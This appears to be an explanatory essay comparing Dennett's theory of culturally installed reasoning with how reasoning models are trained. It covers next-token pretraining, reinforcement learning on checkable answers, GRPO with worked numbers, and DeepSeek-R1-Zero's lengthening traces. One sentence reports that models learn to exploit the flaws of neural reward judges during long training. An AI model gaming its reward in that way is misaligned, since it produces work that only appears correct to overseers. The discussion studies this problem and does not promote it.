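# Human-text imitation and reinforcement learning as sources of AI reasoning patterns

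## Dennett's culturally installed machine and how reasoning models are trained

A reasoning model is a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, that writes out its working before it answers. The working often reads like the notes of a person thinking on paper, who splits the question into steps, checks a figure, or drops one approach and tries another. The model first learns to imitate a huge amount of mostly human text. Its developers then have it attempt problems, and they strengthen whatever led to correct answers. Researchers disagree about how much each kind of training contributes, and their disagreement is related to an older debate in philosophy about where human reasoning comes from.

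The American philosopher Daniel Dennett (1942–2024) held that people acquire slow, deliberate, step-by-step thinking from their culture, mainly through language, rather than being born with it. This is somewhat like installing a program that gives a computer a new ability. Dennett proposed this as part of a theory of consciousness, but his account of reasoning does not depend on that theory being true.

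### A serial machine in a parallel brain

Dennett, in *Consciousness Explained* (1991), starts from the contrast between the brain, which has millions of channels active at once, and deliberate thought, which proceeds roughly one item at a time. Someone planning a route or adding up a bill works through a sequence of steps and keeps very little in mind at each one. Dennett (1993), in *Précis of Consciousness Explained*, describes the brain as a collection of specialised circuits that evolved for jobs such as ducking, recognising faces, throwing and picking berries. These circuits work in parallel without central control. Thought is sequential because one coalition of circuits after another briefly dominates, in an order partly set by learned habits.

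To explain how an orderly sequence could run on such equipment, Dennett borrowed the idea of a virtual machine from computer science. A virtual machine is defined by the rules its states follow, while the hardware or software underneath works differently. A word processor, for example, shows a page, a cursor, and paragraphs that the user can cut and paste. The chip contains no page or paragraph and only moves and combines numbers. Yet pasting reliably brings back what the user cut, even on computers with quite different chips. If the user closes the word processor and opens a chess program, the same hardware runs a different machine. Dennett describes such structures as "made of rules rather than wires", and he concedes in a footnote that purists use the term "virtual machine" more narrowly than he does.

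An ordinary computer with a von Neumann design is serial, passing instructions one at a time through a narrow workspace. Programmers can still make it simulate a parallel network. The program works out what one unit does, stores the result, moves to the next unit, and advances the simulated clock only when it has covered them all. Dennett proposes the reverse, that a parallel brain can simulate something like a serial computer, slowly and wastefully. He thinks people know this simulation as their train of thought. He called it the Joycean machine, after James Joyce, whose novels follow their characters' wandering inner monologues.

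Dennett finds some support for this in the history of computing. Alan Turing arrived at his abstract computing machine by asking what he did when he calculated, which was to pick the rule that applied, apply it, write down the result, look at it and decide what to do next. On this account, the serial computer is a simplified copy of what mathematicians already did in their heads. Dennett adds that programmers find serial machines much easier to program than parallel ones because they can ask themselves what they would do in the machine's place. Both observations are good evidence that people's access to their own thinking is sequential, but neither shows that the sequence comes from culture. To argue that it does, Dennett relies on the fact that the habit seems too recent for evolution to have wired it in, and on a story about how people might have picked it up.

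### From talking to others to talking to oneself

On Dennett's account, culture installs memes. The biologist Richard Dawkins coined the word in 1976 for a unit of culture that spreads by being copied from one mind to another. Dennett's examples include the wheel, the alphabet, the calendar, chess and calculus. Words are memes too, and so are methods, such as a schoolchild's procedure for subtraction. A meme can spread without being useful to the person who carries it, and Dennett allows that some features of the Joycean machine may persist only because they are easily copied.

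Installation begins when a child learns to speak. Within two or three years, as Dennett puts it, the child's brain turns itself into a Swahili or Japanese or English brain. He grants that genes contribute much at this stage and that the human genome probably contains many adaptations for acquiring language. But the words come from other people, and so do the routines of conversation, such as asking someone for help and getting an answer.

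Dennett explains the step from conversation to private thought, which is central to his account, with a "Just So" story that he calls deliberately oversimplified. In the story, early humans have formed the habit of asking each other for information when they are stuck, and whoever hears a request tends to give a helpful reply. One day somebody asks for help when nobody else is near. Hearing their own request triggers the same answering habit that another person's request would, and they answer their own question.

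Telling yourself something you already know is ordinarily useless, so Dennett explicitly assumes that one brain circuit can hold information needed by another circuit it isn't connected to. Speaking aloud sends the information out through the mouth and back in through the ears, where more circuits can pick it up. Dennett calls the result a "virtual wire". With practice, people learn to run this loop silently, which is faster and more private.

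The origin of silent speech explains several of its features. It is slow because it uses nervous tissue that evolved for other purposes. It keeps to one topic at a time, like the conversation it grew out of. At first it can use only the categories of the public language, so if these early humans could say only fifty things to one another, they could say only fifty things to themselves.

Once the loop exists, culture can improve how people use it. Dennett borrows Plato's comparison of the mind to an aviary, where owning the birds is easy but getting the right one to come when called is hard. On this reading, learning to reason means learning ways to call up the thoughts one needs. A teacher who keeps asking a beginner to describe and justify each step teaches two such ways, and the beginner may come to make the same requests of himself. Other habits compensate for particular weaknesses. The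 political scientist Howard Margolis, whom Dennett quotes, observed that people rarely hold their attention on one problem for more than a few tens of seconds, and that they get through longer problems by stopping to restate their interim results. Writing and diagrams help in a similar way. Few people can add two ten-digit numbers without paper or speech, and Dennett suspects that the machine most literate adults run depends on being able to record things outside the head. He expects the resulting sequences to be better than chance at turning up what the thinker needs, but not to be reliable procedures.

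Dennett acknowledges that the comparison with software fails when it comes to installation. A computer can load a program from a disk in an instant because all computers of the same type share a fixed machine language, but brains have no such shared language. For a habit of thought to pass from one brain to another, training has to change millions of connection strengths between the learner's neurons, and the changes will differ from person to person. The transfer therefore has to be social and tolerant of differences. Dennett lists three ways it happens: imitation, reinforcement, and explicit instruction in a language the learner has already picked up through the other two. By reinforcement he means a teacher's rewards, encouragement, disapproval or threats, and also the subtler approval that people give off in conversation without noticing. His account thus includes reinforcement in cultural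 transmission rather than opposing it to culture.

In this sense a habit is culturally installed when a learner gets it from the words and practices of others, as opposed to being born with it or finding it alone. Few human habits fit the description neatly. Dennett's own summary speaks of habits that are "partly idiosyncratic results of self-exploration and partly the predesigned gifts of culture", laid over a good deal of innate design. (He has a larger scheme of evolutionary design processes behind this, which bears on whether the label can extend to machines.)

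### How well the account holds up

Dennett acknowledges that the story of the lone questioner is thin as evidence. He mentions patients with surgically disconnected brain hemispheres who seemed to pass hints from one half to the other by outside routes, such as by pricking the palm with a pencil point so that the pain signal reached the other side. But he warns that researchers who were hoping for such cases may have embellished them.

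Dennett (1994), in *The Role of Language in Intelligence*, a lecture given three years after the book, repeats the suggestion that long trains of thought need the reminders and exhortations that people give themselves in words. He then considers a more serious test of this idea, the counter-evidence collected by the psychologist Merlin Donald. Donald's most striking case was Brother John, a French Canadian monk whose epileptic seizures left him conscious and mobile but without any language, inner or outer, for minutes or hours. During these spells he could still assess what was happening around him, carry out complex skills and operate a tape recorder. Donald also pointed to deaf people who had never acquired a language but still thought in sophisticated ways.

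Dennett answered that Brother John had learned those skills through language, and he compared such wordless thinking to barefoot waterskiing, which a person can do briefly after starting on skis. He had less to offer about deaf people without a language, saying only that nobody yet knew which structures in their brains were indirect products of their ancestors' language. The reply about Brother John is reasonable, but it defends only a claim about how the habits were acquired, and it concedes that some of them can later run without words. On that version of the view, the absence of ordinary language from a piece of thinking is little evidence about whether the thinker learned it from a culture.

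Dennett kept the main idea for the rest of his career. In *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017), he treats language and many other parts of culture and mind as virtual machines. The book, as quoted by the review site SkepDoc, says human thinking is made possible by "a virtual machine made of virtual machines made of virtual machines". It also uses a newer computing comparison. According to The Economist's review, *How humans became intelligent*, the book likens words and other memes to smartphone apps, thinking tools that gave people new powers of reflection and let them question and monitor themselves. In a 2020 interview with Tufts Now, his university's news site, Dennett still named language as the great dividing line between the amoeba and the professor, because it lets people ask themselves questions.

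The newer version is less precise than the 1991 one in at least one respect. *Mental Evolution* (2017), a scholarly review, finds that the book stretches the concept of a meme further than anyone had before, and that this sometimes makes the theory's empirical content hard to pin down. If almost anything a person picks up counts as a meme, the claim that reasoning is made of memes is easy to accept but hard to test. The 1991 version makes more specific claims, since it proposes that people learn words, then converse, then talk to themselves, so it is more useful to compare with the training of a machine.

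### How developers train a reasoning model

A language model is a large network of adjustable numbers that takes in text and outputs probabilities for the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. To produce text, the software picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the network again on the result. Everything the model has written therefore becomes part of the input for what it writes next. The text that a reasoning model produces before its final answer is its reasoning trace, or chain of thought. A reasoning habit is a recurring move in such traces, like checking a result or going back after an error.

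A language model clearly resembles Dennett's picture: it does a great deal of parallel computation for each token, produces tokens one at a time, and takes each one back in as input. But Dennett thought the loop itself was a cultural invention that the brain had to acquire, whereas engineers built it into language models from the start. Training gives the model habits for using the loop.

A small problem can show what happens at each stage. *A shop sells pencils in boxes of 12. Maya buys 7 boxes and gives away 15 pencils. How many does she have left?* The answer is 7 × 12 − 15 = 69.

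**Pretraining.** In this stage the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of mostly human text, which takes in web pages, books, computer code and a great many worked exercises. Suppose that one of the pages contains the pencil problem with a solution. At some point the model receives everything up to "7 × 12 =" and has to assign a probability to each token that might follow. The page continues with "84" (treated here as a single token). The training procedure computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability *p* that the model gave to the token that actually came next:

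loss = −ln *p*

The loss is about 0.5 if the model gave "84" a probability of 0.6, and about 3.0 if it gave 0.05. The procedure then nudges all the adjustable numbers in the direction that would have reduced the loss. It does the same for every other token on the page, including "Maya", "so" and the full stops.

During pretraining, the model learns to predict whatever text is on the page. If a pupil posted "7 × 12 = 74" on a homework forum, "74" is the correct prediction for that page. If a tutor replied that the pupil should check the multiplication, the model learns to predict that reply too. It therefore learns correct arithmetic, typical mistakes, and the ways people catch each other's mistakes by the same method, with no labels to tell them apart.

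The result is a base model, a language model that has been pretrained but not trained further. If it receives only the pencil question, it may well produce a solution, but it may also produce a second question about boxes of crayons, because one question usually follows another on exercise sheets.

**Supervised fine-tuning.** Many developers next train the base model on a much smaller set of chosen examples, each a question with a good response. For the pencil problem, the response might be "Seven boxes of 12 make 84 pencils. Taking away 15 leaves 69." The model still learns by imitation, with the same loss as before, though developers usually calculate it only over the response. The examples leave out text like the forum post with the wrong product, and they teach the model to follow a question with an answer. People may write the responses, or developers may collect them from another model,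 which is called distillation. Some developers skip this stage.

**Reinforcement learning on checkable answers.** Now the model receives the question and nothing else, with no solution to copy. It produces several attempts, which differ because the software picks tokens partly at random. A program finds the final answer in each attempt and compares it with 69. Papers often shorten the name of the method to RLVR, for "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards". Five attempts at the pencil problem might come out like this:

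| What the trace contains | Final answer | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 7 × 12 = 84, then 84 − 15 = 69, in full sentences | 69 | 1 |
| 7 × 12 = 82, then 82 − 15 = 67 | 67 | 0 |
| 7 × 12 = 82, a remark that this looks wrong, 84, then 69 | 69 | 1 |
| 7 × 12 = 86, then 86 − 15 = 69 | 69 | 1 |
| The bare numbers 84 and 69, with no words | 69 | 1 |

The training procedure then adjusts the model so that attempts like the successful ones become more likely and attempts like the failed one less likely. In the basic form of the method, the adjustment applies to the whole attempt, because the check doesn't identify which part made the difference. The trace with a corrected mistake therefore gets the same reward as the one with no mistakes, and so does the trace in the fourth row, where two mistakes happened to cancel. Over thousands of problems, however, bad subtraction usually leads to wrong answers,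 so checking final answers indirectly discourages mistakes in the earlier steps, but only to the extent that those mistakes affect the answer.

Researchers often describe a model's ability at this stage by pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of *k* sampled attempts is correct. The pencil problem counts as solved at *k* = 5 if any of the five rows ends in 69. Many developers also add terms to the basic reward, such as credit for a tidy format or a penalty meant to keep the model's wording close to what it was before this stage began. The penalty is based on KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The method works without these additions.

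### Copied words and rewarded results

Training on a human text of 500 tokens gives a model 500 targets, each a token that a person wrote. When the model instead generates a 500-token trace and is rewarded only for whether the final answer is right, it gets at most one bit of information, about that answer alone. The reward would be the same if the trace switched between English and Chinese mid-sentence (language mixing), or if its words moved away from their ordinary meanings over the course of training (language drift), as long as the answer was correct.

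But the attempts in the table come from a model that had already learned from an immense amount of human explanation. The remark that 82 looks wrong is the sort of thing a tutor writes on a pupil's homework. Reinforcement may mostly make such inherited moves more frequent, which researchers call selection or sharpening. It may also build ways of working that no text contained. The table can't distinguish these possibilities, because a trace gets the same reward whether the model copied it or stumbled on it.

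Dennett lists reinforcement alongside imitation and instruction, but he had in mind a different kind from the one used to train reasoning models. His comes from people, who hear how a learner talks and frown at an explanation they cannot follow. The program that compares a model's answer with 69 checks only that number. Yet nobody was listening to the lone questioner in Dennett's story either, and that habit spread because it got results. It is unclear what to call a way of reasoning that begins as a copy of human talk and then develops under a test that checks only the answer.

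## What a model learns about reasoning by imitating human text

Adding up the penalty −ln *p* over all the tokens of a document, *x*₁, *x*₂, … *x*_T, gives the next-token loss for the whole document:

L = −Σₜ ln *p*(*x*ₜ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ₋₁)

The vertical bar means "given", so each probability depends on the tokens that came before. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the loss is low when the model would have been likely to generate that exact document.

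Suppose that 100 web pages pose the same puzzle. The author gives the right answer on 70 of them and a popular wrong one on the other 30, and nothing earlier on the page hints at which will follow. A model that assigns a probability of 0.7 to the right answer and 0.3 to the wrong one has an average loss of about 0.61 at that point. If it instead assigns 0.99 and 0.01, its average loss rises to about 1.39, because it gave so little probability to the answer that appears on 30 of the pages. Minimizing the loss therefore favors imitating the authors, including their mistakes. Real pages usually do contain hints, such as the spelling or the kind of site, and a model that uses them can learn how both careful and careless authors would continue.

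### Procedures as well as phrases

Some tokens in a worked solution, like the "therefore" before a final answer, are easy to predict from wording alone, while the number after an equals sign is harder. A model could memorise common sums, but most long sums appear on few pages or none, so memorised answers help little with new ones. A network that has some way to calculate will have a lower loss across all these sums. Learning to predict solutions can therefore teach a model a method as well as the phrases that usually accompany it.

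Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked for signs of this in two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. They wanted to know which pretraining documents had contributed most to particular answers. Removing each document and retraining the model would have taken far too much computation, so they used influence functions, which estimate how the log-probability of an answer would change if one document counted slightly more or less in training. For each model, they scored 5 million documents, about 2.5 billion tokens, against 80 questions. Half of the questions asked for facts, such as the height of the tallest mountain, and half required simple mathematics, such as two-step arithmetic or finding the slope of a line through two points.

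Documents that helped with one slope question tended to help with other slope questions that used different numbers. This pattern was mostly absent for factual questions. For 55% of the factual questions put to the smaller model, the answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents. For reasoning questions, the researchers found an answer there only twice with the smaller model and never with the larger one. Lower-ranked documents did contain answers to individual steps for 13 of 20 arithmetic questions, so these answers were not simply missing from the sample. The high-ranking documents often showed how to do the calculation instead. Formulas or code for finding a slope appeared in the top 100 documents for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger one.

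The sample covers only a small part of the pretraining data. Ruis and colleagues acknowledge that rare documents outside it could matter more, but they consider this unlikely because the highly ranked documents were so relevant. The shared influence was also mostly limited to problems of the same type. The study is therefore good evidence that models learn particular methods from text, much as Dennett's schoolchild learns a procedure for subtraction, but weak evidence that they learn a general reasoning skill.

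Later experiments changed the training data directly, which is a better test of cause and effect. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) reports that training a model on sequences generated by simple algorithms improves its algorithmic reasoning, and that different kinds of sequence improve different skills. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) finds that training briefly on such data first also improves later pretraining on language, code and mathematics. Although people designed the algorithms, the sequences contain no human explanations to imitate, so models can apparently learn at least some of what they need for reasoning without them.

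### Why intermediate steps help

An encyclopedia's page on France gives the capital as Paris, and its page on Paris describes an oceanic climate. Neither page need mention the climate of France's capital. Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023), in *Why think step by step?*, use this example to explain why writing out steps helps a model, even though the steps bring in no new data. Suppose that *A* and *C* seldom appear together in training, but each often appears with *B*, and that *A* tells you nothing more about *C* once you know *B*. Then

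P(*C* | *A*) = Σ_B P(*C* | *B*) P(*B* | *A*)

If *A* makes *B* 90% likely, and *C* is 80% likely with *B* and 20% likely without it, then *C* is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% likely given *A*. A model that has learned both links can approximate this by first writing down whether *B* is true, then estimating *C* from that, and averaging over several tries. A model that answers immediately has no training examples of *A* and *C* together to draw on, and it tends to give a probability close to how common *C* is overall.

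Prystawski and colleagues proved a version of this for a chain of variables in which the training data shows only neighbours together. They then trained small language models from scratch on ten artificial networks, each with 100 variables that could be 0 or 1. The training text consisted of lines such as "X42=1" in random order. Each sample covered a cluster of variables close together in the network, and the researchers made sure that certain pairs never appeared in the same sample. The models' estimates for those pairs were more accurate if the model generated other variables before the target. This benefit depended on the clusters matching the network's real connections, and it largely disappeared when each sample included almost every variable or grouped variables that had little to do with each other. A model trained on all the variables together, including the test pairs, needed more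 than three times as much training to do as well by answering directly as a model that was trained on local clusters and generated intermediate variables first.

This resembles Dennett's virtual wire, which carries information between brain circuits that have no direct connection. The training text contained only lists of values, with no reasoning to imitate, but the models still produced useful intermediate steps because they had learned which variables belonged together. The experiment used a very simple world, and Prystawski and colleagues note that people also reason with abstract principles. Still, the result suggests that a written trace is useful partly because knowledge is scattered across documents, and that it would have this use even if no author had ever written out their reasoning.

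### Language as a medium for thought

In *Language and Thought*, the philosopher Daniel Rothschild (2024) argues that language models support Dennett's view of what language does for a mind. His premise is that only AI systems with extensive training on language reason well across many subjects, such as physical objects, other people's goals and numbers. Systems that learned from images or by playing games became very good at narrower tasks.

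Rothschild's explanation is that language is compact. A sentence saying your bicycle has been stolen takes roughly 200 bits, while a low-quality 15-second video of the theft takes about 12 million. The video also records what the bicycle and the thief look like, and a system predicting the next frame has to deal with all of that. The sentence includes only what matters for most conclusions, so it has far fewer possible continuations. Dennett instead thought language was useful because words give the mind new objects to re-examine at leisure. But Rothschild thinks the result favours Dennett's 1996 speculation that a mind with language may be so unlike one without it that calling both "minds" is a mistake. He says a system with no language training would refute his premise if it could continue videos in ways that showed strong causal and numerical reasoning. In a 2026 note, he adds that reasoning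 models support his conclusions.

The neuroscientist Evelina Fedorenko and her colleagues, whom Rothschild quotes, hold that language is mainly a tool for communication, and that it reflects the sophistication of human thought without producing it. If they are right, models may reason well because text records the results of thinking that people did largely without language. Rothschild replies that language can make some inferences much easier without being necessary for any of them. He also concedes that models show only what is possible, since they train on far more text than a person encounters in a lifetime and lack the abilities people have before they learn to speak. The objection seriously weakens models as evidence about human brains, but it weakens the claim that models get their reasoning from human culture much less, because the text is a cultural product however its authors thought.

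### Human-like errors in logic

People often judge an argument by whether they believe its conclusion, which psychologists call a content effect. For example, most people see that this argument is invalid: all students read, some people who read are professors, and therefore some students are professors. If "professors" is replaced with "people who write essays", many accept the argument, although it is invalid for the same reason.

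Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, gave newly written logic problems to several language models and human participants. On arguments like the one above, all the models and the people were more accurate when the believable answer was also the logical one. Problems that people found harder also tended to be harder for the models, even among problems of the same kind.

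The study also used the Wason selection task. Participants see four cards showing D, F, 3 and 7, and choose which to turn over to test the rule that a card with D on one side has 3 on the other. The right cards are D and 7, but many people choose D and 3. People do better when the rule is about something familiar, like the legal drinking age. The five models also did better with realistic rules, though for two of them the difference was only marginally significant. Overall, the models did better than the human participants and made a somewhat different mix of mistakes.

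Lampinen and colleagues offer two explanations. The models may have copied bad inferences that people wrote down. Or they may have learned to rely on plausibility because most text describes believable things, so doing this lowers the next-token loss even if no author ever reasons badly. Their experiments can't show which explanation is right. The models would have picked up a reasoning habit from people only if the first is right. If the second is right, people and models each found the same shortcut because they had similar experience of the world.

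Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, found content effects in newer models too. They measured how much more accurate a model was when plausibility and logic agreed, on a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means plausibility decides everything. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B scored 0.348 when it answered at once and 0.096 when it wrote out its reasoning first. For Qwen3-14B, which Alibaba had trained to produce long reasoning traces, the score fell from 0.213 to 0.014.

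The cause of the bias was still present inside the models. Bertolazzi and colleagues found one direction in the models' internal activity that corresponded to "valid" and another to "plausible". The two were similar even when the models wrote out their reasoning, and adding the "plausible" direction could change whether a model judged an argument valid. Researchers were still working on the problem in 2026. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) describes a competition that year that tested systems on 960 arguments and lowered their scores for content effects. One entry, *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), used software to translate each argument into formal logic and a theorem prover to check whether it was valid.

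### Traces of next-token training after reinforcement

Imitating human text also produces error patterns that don't look human. In *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) predicted from the training objective that a next-token predictor would do worse when the right answer was an unlikely piece of text, even on tasks where likelihood is irrelevant. One test used a shift cipher, which moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, so decoding takes the same steps whatever the message is. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when they were likely sentences, but only 13% when they were unlikely strings of words. When it reversed the order of a list of words, its accuracy was 97% for likely results and 53% for unlikely ones.

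GPT-4 also did worse on rare tasks. It handled ciphers that shift each letter by 13 places much better than those that shift by 12, and the 13-place shift is over 100 times more common in internet text. McCoy and colleagues compare such weaknesses to human back pain, which comes partly from walking upright with a body plan that evolved for four legs.

In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated several of the tests on a preview version of OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, to check whether reinforcement learning removes these effects. The model was often much more accurate than earlier ones, but its accuracy on the shift cipher still ranged from 47% for the least likely messages to 92% for the most likely. Its disadvantage on rare tasks had mostly gone, but it came back when the researchers made the tasks harder, for example by asking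 for lists in reverse alphabetical order when every word began with *i*. The model was almost perfect at building acronyms from either the second letters of words or the first (99.9% against 100%), but it used far more tokens on the second-letter version.

Reinforcement learning reduced the effects of next-token training without eliminating them. How much it reduced them is unclear, because McCoy and colleagues compared o1 with older models and other companies' models, and had no access to o1's base model. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) gives a similar example from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. When asked to encode two nonsense words, R1 could work out the letters correctly in its trace, but it misspelled the final answer in all five attempts. This example is a single question, and both o1 and R1 are now old. Newer models may solve such ciphers almost every time, in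 which case the length of their traces would be more informative than their accuracy.

### What the written record leaves out

Most text records reasoning that its author has tidied up for readers, so a base model gets far more practice at explanation than at the search that came before it. A mathematician may spend a month on approaches that fail and then publish a three-page proof. Textbook solutions tend to go straight from the question to the answer. Some pages omit the working altogether. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) studies a simplified version of this situation, in which models first train on a mixture of short sequences and longer ones that spell out the steps.

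Some human text does record failed attempts, such as forum threads where people post them and others correct them. Researchers have also counted how often habits like checking and backtracking occur in mathematical web text. Recent collections also contain text that earlier models wrote. Ruis and colleagues found that material from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, was ten times more common among the most influential documents for reasoning than chance would predict. The reason could be the back-and-forth between users or, equally, the large amount of code and mathematics on the sites.

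Even in reasoning models, real changes of plan seem uncommon. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026) counted a change only if the trace contained both a verbal cue and a revised approach. On a crossword task, between 0.96% and 1.83% of R1's traces met this standard, depending on how much randomness the researchers allowed in its output. Traces with such a change were usually less likely to end in a correct answer. Models may learn the words people use when they change their minds more easily than they learn to change approach at the right moment.

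This limits the comparison with inner speech. The people in Dennett's story took part in conversations before they began to question themselves. A model in pretraining has only the written side of human exchanges, and almost none of what people said to themselves between sentences. When a base model appears to think aloud, it is mostly imitating someone explaining something to a reader. Dennett also thought that people discover some of their mental habits by trying things out on themselves. Pretraining has no equivalent, because the model only predicts existing text and gets no feedback on attempts of its own.

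## How reinforcement learning changes a reasoning trace

Reinforcement learning gives a model feedback on its own attempts, which pretraining cannot do. The best-documented large example is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a forerunner of DeepSeek-R1 trained by the Chinese company DeepSeek. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025) describes how the company applied reinforcement learning on checkable answers directly to a base model with 671 billion parameters. It skipped supervised fine-tuning, which would have given the model chosen examples of good reasoning to imitate, so the changes in the model's traces during training came from reinforcement learning.

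### One training step

DeepSeek used an algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). In reinforcement learning, a model that chooses actions is called a policy, and here the actions are tokens. In each training step, the model wrote 16 attempts at each of 32 questions. A program then scored every attempt. For mathematics, it compared the final answer with a reference answer, and for programming, it ran the code against tests. The model earned a second reward, with equal weight, for putting its reasoning and its answer inside the right pairs of tags.

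GRPO converts these rewards into advantages. An attempt's advantage measures how much better or worse it did than the other attempts at the same question:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the 16 rewards) / (standard deviation of the 16 rewards)

Suppose that 4 of the 16 attempts at the pencil problem end in 69, and that all 16 have their tags in order. The format reward is then the same for every attempt and cancels out. That leaves four rewards of 1 and twelve of 0:

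- mean = 4/16 = 0.25
- standard deviation = √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433
- advantage of a correct attempt = (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ +1.73
- advantage of a wrong attempt = (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ −0.58

The same calculation for other numbers of correct attempts gives larger advantages to whichever result is rarer:

| Correct attempts out of 16 | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
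| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 |

When only one of 16 attempts at a question succeeds, its reward is far above the mean, so training strongly reinforces it. If all 16 succeed or all fail, every reward equals the mean, and the model learns nothing from that question about how to answer it correctly.

The training procedure then adjusts the model to increase the average of the following quantity over the 16 attempts:

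min(ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ) − β D_KL

Here ρᵢ is the probability the current model gives the attempt, divided by the probability given by the version that wrote it. This ratio starts at 1. Raising it increases the quantity if the advantage is positive, and lowering it increases the quantity if the advantage is negative. The clip function removes any further benefit once the ratio rises above 1 + ε in the first case or falls below 1 − ε in the second, which keeps one batch of attempts from changing the model too much. The last term is the KL divergence penalty.

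The probability of an attempt is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the procedure applies the same advantage to every token. In the attempt that corrects its own mistake, the wrong product 82 and the remark that it looks wrong both get +1.73. Training distinguishes them only over many attempts, because 82 also appears in attempts that end in 67, where it gets −0.58, while the remark appears more often in attempts that recover.

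An older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), usually trains a second network to estimate how much reward a half-written attempt will earn. Guo and colleagues point out that this estimate is especially hard to make for long traces, because the model may later retract what it has written. GRPO needs no second network because it compares finished attempts with each other.

### What the reward leaves free

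Neither of R1-Zero's rewards scored the wording of the reasoning. The model had to put its reasoning between tags, but it could write anything there. DeepSeek also chose not to use a neural network to judge the reasoning, because it had found that models learn to exploit the flaws of such judges during long training. The prompt described thinking in human terms, saying that an assistant "first thinks about the reasoning process in the mind" before answering, but it gave no example of what the thinking should look like.

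The KL penalty could in principle have kept the traces close to ordinary text, since it compares the model's probabilities with those of a reference model. If *R* is the probability of an attempt under the reference model divided by its probability under the current one, the penalty is

β (*R* − ln *R* − 1)

The penalty is zero when the two models agree. If an attempt is half as likely as it was under the reference model, *R* is 2 and the part in brackets is about 0.31. DeepSeek set β to 0.001, so the penalty is about 0.0003, compared with advantages of 1.73 and −0.58 in the worked example.

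DeepSeek also replaced the reference model with the latest version of the model every 400 steps, in a run of 10,400 steps. Guo and colleagues wanted to leave the model room to explore while keeping training stable. As a result, the penalty mostly slowed the model's movement away from its own recent wording. After the first 400 steps, the penalty no longer tied the model directly to the base model that had learned to imitate human text. Guo and colleagues found R1-Zero's traces hard to read, and some mixed English and Chinese.

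### Longer traces and the "aha moment"

DeepSeek skipped supervised fine-tuning because it hypothesised that "human-defined reasoning patterns may limit model exploration". Guo and colleagues argue that the answers people write for models to copy often leave out reflection and checking. Tidied-up solutions in pretraining text leave out the same steps. The team reasoned that a model learning from its own attempts might find useful steps that nobody had written down for it.

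During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and to 86.7% when the researchers took the most common answer from several attempts. On MATH, a larger set of competition problems, accuracy on the easier levels soon reached 90% to 95% and stayed there, while accuracy on the hardest level rose from about 55% to about 90%. The model's responses grew much longer, and it used the extra tokens to check results and try other approaches.

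To track the change in wording, the researchers asked three experts to suggest words that signal reflection, then merged the suggestions into a list of ten that included "wait", "mistake", "but" and "check". The count of these words rose five- to sevenfold during training. Some of that increase may reflect longer traces, which would contain more of such common words even if the style had stayed the same. "Wait" increased more abruptly. It was nearly absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000.

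Guo and colleagues call this sudden rise an "aha moment" and illustrate it with the model's attempt to solve √(*a* − √(*a* + *x*)) = *x*. The model squared both sides, rearranged, squared again, and reached an equation containing *x*⁴. Later it wrote: "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." It then started over. The published excerpt ends soon after the restart, and the new attempt begins by squaring both sides, as the first did. The example is good evidence that the model had started to interrupt itself, but it doesn't show a new idea.

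A change in the length limit may also help explain the timing. DeepSeek cut off attempts at 32,768 tokens until about step 8,200, then doubled the limit to 65,536. Guo and colleagues attribute a jump in both accuracy and response length at that step to the new limit. A trace that is cut off before giving an answer gets no accuracy reward, so raising the limit makes long rechecking more likely to be rewarded. This could have contributed to the spikes in "wait", although the word had begun to appear thousands of steps earlier. Although the model lengthened its traces without a reward for length, the engineers' control over the maximum is hard to reconcile with the claim elsewhere in the same work that the growth in thinking time was "driven solely by intrinsic adaptation rather than external modifications".

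Reinforcement learning may have created the habit of rechecking or made an existing one more common. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the base model's training data already included a large amount of worked reasoning.

### Where the change sits

After reinforcement learning, a model can write a reasoning trace that looks very different from the base model's, even if the two models' predictions are similar for most tokens. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) compares the next-token probabilities of base models and their reinforcement-trained versions, and finds that only a small fraction of these distributions shift substantially.

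An invented example shows how so few tokens could matter. Suppose that the model has just written "7 × 12 = 82". The base model continues with "wait" 5% of the time and carries on with the subtraction 95% of the time, while the trained model writes "wait" 60% of the time. The KL divergence between the two at this point is

0.6 ln(0.6/0.05) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.95) ≈ 1.15

If the trained model gives the obvious next word in the middle of a sentence a 98% probability and the base model gives it 97%, the divergence at that point is only about 0.002. But when a model writes "wait", all the text that follows depends on the choice of that word.

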